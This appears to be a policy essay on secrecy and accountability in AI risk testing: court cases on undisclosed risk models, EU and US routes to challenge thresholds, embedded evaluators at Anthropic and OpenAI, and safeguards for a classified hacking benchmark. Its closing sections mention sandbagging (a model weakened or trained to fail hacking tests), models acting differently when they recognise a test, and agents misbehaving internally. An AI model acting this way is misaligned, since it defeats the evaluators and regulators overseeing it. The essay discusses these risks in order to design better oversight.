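Civil-rights groups challenged the law that authorized the system. The government told The Hague District Court (2020) that it could not disclose the risk model because citizens might then adjust their conduct. A minister, Tamara van Ark, had earlier given parliament a similar warning. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* counters that people already knew or expected many of the model's factors.

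"Adjusting conduct" can mean evading a check or complying with the rules. One published example of a warning sign was a person who rents several garages and registers several vehicles in a short time. Somebody hiding income could evade that check by registering the vehicles in a cousin's name. But a benefit claimant who learns that officials compare addresses might report a move promptly, which is what the government wants. The government could have published checks like the address comparison with little harm.

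Secrecy also damaged the government's defence. The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn from data, but the judges could not verify this because they had not been shown the model either. They noted that officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, which created a risk of discrimination that nobody outside could check. They accepted that fraud was a serious problem, but ruled that the law violated the right to private life because it gave no insight into the model and too few other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. For instance, no independent body reviewed each project in advance.

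Even so, The Hague District Court refused to order the government to disclose the risk model. It said that a separate administrative procedure was available for that, and that the law's invalidity did not in itself require disclosure. The government lost the legal power to use the model and, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, did not appeal.

AI developers could not simply copy this argument, because the judgment rests on the privacy of individuals. Its reasoning about safeguards is still useful to a regulator with a held-out test. If an independent body had checked the questions and scoring, the regulator could give a court a reason to trust a test it can't publish.

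### Could a developer challenge an AI threshold?

To make a government reveal its model, a challenger needs a decision to contest, a right that the decision affects, and a way to overcome the exceptions for secrets. The EU's rules provide the first two. The American framework probably does not, and Britain has no formal decisions about AI models to contest.

#### Europe

When a provider notifies the European Commission that its AI model has passed 10^25 operations, it may argue that the model, as an exception, does not present systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. EU law requires the Commission to give its reasons and to let a company facing an adverse decision see the file, except for other firms' business secrets.

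That last exception could matter a great deal, because a provider may need to show that its AI model is well behind the most advanced ones. Suppose its model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train but performs poorly. Public benchmarks would help, but the most relevant evidence might be in confidential reports that competitors have sent to the Commission. Servier faced the same problem. The Commission already has a partial solution in competition cases, where it sometimes lets a company's outside advisers examine rivals' data in a supervised room.

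If the Commission designates a model that is below the threshold, the provider would have a stronger claim to see the reasoning, because the Act lists the criteria without weighting them. The provider could fairly ask why 20,000 business users counted for more than a mediocre benchmark score. The provider can also ask the Commission to reassess the designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

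Challenging the number itself would be much harder. Legislators wrote 10^25 into the Act, and EU courts give them wide discretion over technical choices. The number also had no official risk model behind it that a court could order anyone to release. If the Commission changed the threshold, though, it would have to give reasons that a court could review. Keeping a number that nobody has properly explained may therefore be legally safer for the Commission than replacing it.

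#### The United States

The first obstacle in the American framework is that it describes review as "voluntary". The duty to invite comments applies to rules with the force of law, and a developer that may decline a review has no obvious legal duty to challenge. It would have to show that the review is compulsory in practice, for example because officials punish companies that refuse. Conner's description of a "de facto" licensing system lends some support to that argument, but a court would want evidence that refusing has consequences.

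The label need not decide the outcome. NICE's advice does not bind doctors either, but British judges still required a high standard of fairness because a drug that NICE does not recommend will reach far fewer patients. American courts also look at practical effects when they decide whether an agency has really made a rule. If federal agencies or major customers began to refuse AI models that had skipped the review, a developer's case would be much stronger.

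National security is the second obstacle. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the duty to invite comments. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified records. It also exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, which could cover much of what developers send to the government. Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials about what would help an enemy.

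Companies keep some rights even when the government cites national security. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. By analogy, if the government blocked an AI model's release, the developer could ask for the unclassified evidence, though probably not for the test questions. But Ralls had lost property it already owned. A developer that agreed to a voluntary review has lost less, and may not want to sue the officials who will review its next model.

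The public's position is even weaker. Protect Democracy is suing for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act because anyone can request records under that law without having suffered an injury. But under the Act, a judge can only order officials to release improperly withheld documents, and can't stop them from using the framework on the grounds that the public had no chance to comment on it.

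A compulsory system would change this. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act and officials refused to approve an AI model, the developer could challenge that refusal as a binding decision. Officials who relied on a risk model would then have to explain choices such as placing a data point at hour 17, unless Congress provided otherwise.

### When a duty to disclose blocks the rule

A government that may use only evidence it can publish will sometimes have to ignore the best evidence. Michael Rawlins, NICE's chairman, made this argument in Servier's case. Data on new drugs are often unpublished, and he said that refusing confidential data could deny patients good treatments or expose them to dangerous ones. NICE also could not promise to keep the data confidential and then disclose them, because researchers would stop supplying any.

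Critics made a similar objection to a rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in January 2021. The rule required the agency to give more weight to studies of pollution's health effects if outsiders could check the underlying data. Andrew Wheeler, who then led the agency, and other supporters said the public should be able to examine the science behind expensive regulations. Critics replied that medical researchers promise their subjects privacy, so the rule would count against some of the strongest evidence. Their main example was a Harvard study that followed about 8,000 people in six cities and linked fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths.

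A federal judge threw out the EPA's rule within a month, because the agency had relied on a power to manage its internal affairs that did not cover such a rule. The judge did not decide whether the policy was a good one. The history of that study suggests a better solution, which is to have independent researchers reanalyse the confidential data. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, arranged this in the late 1990s, and the researchers largely confirmed the result without publishing anyone's medical records.

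President Trump returned to the subject in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order requires agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code, where practicable. Supporters see it as a remedy for research that nobody can replicate. Many scientists object that it puts political appointees in charge of enforcing the standards, who could then use a demand for reproducibility to dismiss findings they dislike. Long health studies and research on one-off disasters are especially vulnerable to this because they are hard to repeat.

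On its face, the 2025 order would favour publishing a federal AI risk model. But it has exceptions for national security and confidential business information, and like most executive orders, it doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

If Congress turned the EPA's approach into a strict rule for AI, regulators could not act on a virology test whose questions are too dangerous to publish, or on experts' confidential ratings of an attack plan. A developer could also stop regulators from using an alarming result by refusing to let them publish it.

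## Which parts should be public, and who should check the rest?

A government can safely publish most of what it uses to regulate an AI model, including the threshold, the reasons for it, the counting and scoring rules, and its decision. It has good reason to withhold dangerous test questions and AI models' answers to them. Reviewers who are free to disagree with officials in public should see and check the withheld material. The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 have some of that freedom, but only because the companies agreed to it.

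### The case for secrecy

A test of hacking ability may use real flaws that software makers have not fixed yet, so anyone who read the questions would learn where to attack. Publishing the scoring software can be just as dangerous, because someone could use the tasks and an automatic scorer in reinforcement learning to train an open-weight AI model to hack.

Publishing the test's tasks also spoils the test, and the agency then has to pay for new tasks. If an expert who charges $150 an hour needs 20 hours to write one good hacking task, a test with 200 tasks would cost $600,000.

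Developers also have secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Keeping commercial secrets can also serve safety, because publishing a document that shows why one developer's AI models are improving so fast would help other developers speed up.

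Publication can't be undone, which is a good reason to wait when officials don't know how much harm it would do. But a flawed secret test could let a developer release the weights of a dangerous AI model, which can't be undone either.

Showing secrets to a few reviewers carries a smaller risk of the same kind. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen its key to public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but regards both incidents as near misses. If ten organizations hold a secret and each independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one leaks it is 18% (1 − 0.98^10).

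### Hiding only what is dangerous

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) argues that "specific, targeted restrictions" can do this without hiding the whole process. Londoño sees no good reason to hide the criteria or the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". He thinks evaluations are meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and people can't trust that opinion if they don't know who gave it or how. If officials decide in secret, people may suspect them of approving a model out of favouritism or blocking it because of a grudge.

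He is clearly right about definitions, since an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing which AI models a rule covers. Criteria need more care. If officials announced that an AI model fails if it can break into a particular make of power-station controller, they would reveal where they think the weakness is. They could avoid this by referring to industrial control systems in general.

Someone also needs to check targeted redactions, because officials can hide an embarrassing fact by calling it dangerous. When Protect Democracy sued for the White House framework, officials withheld all 60 pages of the records they had found, including the framework.

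### What to publish, part by part

| Part | What publication adds to accountability | What it gives to gaming or misuse | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold number | Firms can tell whether the rule covers them | Developers can stop just below it | Publish |
| Reasons for it | Anyone can argue that it is wrong or out of date | Very little, unless they describe secret intelligence | Publish, with any intelligence removed |
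| Counting rules | Developers can comply, and lawyers can find gaps | Developers can move work into excluded stages | Publish, and have auditors check records |
| Scoring method | Outsiders can see what counts as success and how many attempts an AI model gets | Some help in preparing; scoring software may help train attackers | Publish the rules, but withhold dangerous software |
| Test questions | Outsiders can judge whether the test fits the danger | Spoils the test and may teach attackers | Withhold, apart from harmless samples |
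| Raw results | Outsiders can check totals and query odd findings | Answers may contain working attacks | Publish totals, uncertainty and number of runs; show reviewers the rest |
| Risk-model code | Outsiders can change assumptions and see what matters | Developers learn what lowers the estimate | Publish, with dangerous details removed |
| Expert estimates | Others can see disagreements and later compare estimates with events | Firms may put pressure on experts | Publish the numbers, without showing who gave which |
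| Decision | The developer and the public can challenge it | May draw attackers to a dangerous AI model | Publish, with grounds and marked redactions |

The scoring method deserves more attention than it usually gets. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR chose to score it. A regulator that published only the score would have left out those choices, which were the most important judgement in the test.

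Whether to publish a risk model's code is harder to decide. AI developers would study the code as carefully as banks study the Federal Reserve's stress tests, but they would have less room to exploit it. A bank can move billions of dollars into loans whose losses the stress test underestimates, while a developer has only a few AI models. In the cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues, a developer would affect the estimate mainly through its AI model's test scores, since the other inputs come from experts and past records. If officials run those tests themselves, using questions the developer hasn't seen, knowing the code gives the developer little opportunity to game the estimate.

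Raw results can help attackers even when published without the answers. A total score shows roughly how capable an AI model is, but a breakdown might show which model is best at attacking hospitals. Publishing expert estimates can also cause problems, because an expert who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to give a high risk estimate if the developer can see who gave it. A regulator could publish the experts' names and financial ties separately from their estimates, although this offers little protection on a panel of three.

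A government that publishes its rules should also publish its procedure for updating them, so that it doesn't use openness as an excuse to keep old numbers.

### The evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

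METR had much weaker rights a few months earlier. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

#### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

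METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and taken no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

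METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to state whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

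Redactions mattered less in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the evaluators left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. That pilot examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. An evaluator who studies why a company is progressing so fast will learn more that rivals would like to know, and will probably be able to publish less of what they find.

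The access still revealed an important difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less sure in the private version and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July AI models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

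These findings count against the harshest criticism of METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it still published less reassuring conclusions than Anthropic did. Gyges is right about authority, though, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to do anything.

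#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but much less sense for a judgement that a risk is too high.

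Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their arrangements, which differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, employee-like | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with staff OpenAI approves |
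| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | That the company redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

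According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about AI models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

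METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of AI models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an outside assessment, but he welcomes the programme as a whole.

OpenAI has not yet delivered the access it promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

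Access alone would not be enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because the science of losing control of AI is so immature that outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement. Published evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, bring in scientists who stand to gain much less than company employees from faster progress, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic falls well short of that standard because of the redactions.

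#### What governments still can't see

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted METR assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, writing in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

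Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's reasons justify keeping the material from rival developers, but the company has already trusted METR with it and has not explained why a committee bound to confidentiality would be different. Politicians might well be more likely to leak, but the two sides could negotiate safeguards, such as letting members read the document in a supervised room.

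Britain's AI Security Institute depends on the companies' cooperation too. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest AI model to the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. The government maintained in a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) that the institute continues to test the most capable AI models before deployment. The press reports and the government's answer may both be accurate, because a voluntary arrangement can cover some AI models and not others.

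### A classified test that decides whether a model may be released

Suppose Congress made the National Security Agency's classified hacking benchmark compulsory. Developers must add safeguards before releasing any AI model that solves at least 60% of the benchmark's 200 tasks. A new model scores 62%. Officials may have changed the threshold, run the test badly or chosen tasks unlike real attacks, and the developer may have submitted a weakened version of the model. Each arrangement below would catch some of these problems and miss others.

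#### Held-out questions with a public method

The agency could publish the skills it tests, the time and tools it allows, the number of attempts and the pass mark. It could also publish sample tasks based on flaws that software makers fixed years ago. The developer could then write its own practice tasks and estimate its AI model's score long before asking for approval. If the model solved 40% of the practice tasks but scored 62% on the official test, the developer could reasonably ask why. But it couldn't tell whether the agency's secret tasks matched the published description.

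#### Committing to the test in advance

Cryptography can show that officials did not change the test after seeing the result. Before the AI model arrives, the agency puts the tasks, scoring rules and pass mark in a file and calculates

C = h(T, r)

where T is the file, r is a long random number that the agency keeps secret, and h is a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short code. The agency publishes the code C. Later it shows T and r to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches. Changing one character of the file would produce a different code, and with a good hash function nobody can find a second file that gives the same code.

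The random number keeps people from guessing the pass mark. Without it, anyone could calculate the codes for all 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matched the agency's code.

The agency could also publish a separate code for each task, so that a reviewer could check a sample. If officials had replaced 10 of the 200 tasks, a reviewer who checked 30 at random would have an 81% chance of finding at least one replacement. The agency must not make more than one commitment for each test, or it could commit to both a lenient version and a harsh one, then reveal whichever suited it. The method is inexpensive and reveals nothing to attackers, but it doesn't show whether the test is a good one.

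#### Cleared reviewers

Someone has to read the tasks to judge whether they resemble real attacks. The agency could let people with security clearances read them along with the AI model's answers. These reviewers would then publish a short statement on whether the test fits its public description, whether officials followed their own rules, and whether they agree with the decision. Florida's commission on hurricane models similarly holds a public vote after inspecting secret material in private.

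The reviewers' rights matter more than their number. If the agency chooses the reviewers and can edit their conclusions, the developer has little reason to trust the review. A court or an independent inspector could choose them instead. The reviewers should also be able to state how redactions affected their conclusions, as METR and Apollo Research can. Reviewers' ties to the agency would still be a problem, because many people with both a security clearance and hacking skills have probably worked for the agency or its contractors.

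#### A second team

A second cleared team could run the same tasks on the same AI model to catch mistakes such as a wrong setting or broken software. Suppose the second team's result is 55%, 7 percentage points below the official one. Two runs of a 200-task test can typically differ by up to about 5 points through luck alone, so the gap would not prove that either team had made a mistake. It would show that the AI model is too close to the pass mark for one run to show whether it passes. The agency should therefore announce in advance how it will combine the scores, so that it can't pick the one it prefers.

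A second team that repeated a test would reproduce any flaw in its tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Expertise matters partly because a repeatable test can still use badly chosen tasks.

#### Rival tests side by side

Another laboratory could write its own hacking test from scratch and run it on the same AI models. If the official test put one model above the pass mark and another below it, but two independent tests ranked them the other way round, officials would have to explain what their tasks measure that the others don't. The British institute has the skills to provide a rival test, but under present arrangements it would need the developers' permission. Even independent tests may miss the same new attacks if the teams that wrote them learned from the same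 past ones.

#### Release after a delay

Many hacking tasks become less dangerous once software makers fix the flaws and users install the fixes. The agency could promise to publish each task a year after both had happened, unless reviewers agreed that the technique was still dangerous. Historians could then check whether officials had treated some companies more harshly than others, much as economists can study the Federal Reserve's old forecasts. Publication would come too late to help the blocked developer, which would probably have moved on to newer AI models before anyone could show that the test was wrong.

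#### Evaluators inside the developer

Evaluators embedded with the developer could compare the version of the AI model it submitted with the one it released, and look for signs that it had trained the model to do badly on hacking tasks. They would not need to see the classified tasks, but they would need a legal right to tell the agency what they found, because a confidentiality agreement with the developer might otherwise stop them.

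They could also watch for dangers that arise before an AI model is ready for approval. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have prevented incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while its developer is using it internally, and it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A law that controls only release would also let the developer keep using a model internally after it had failed its tests.
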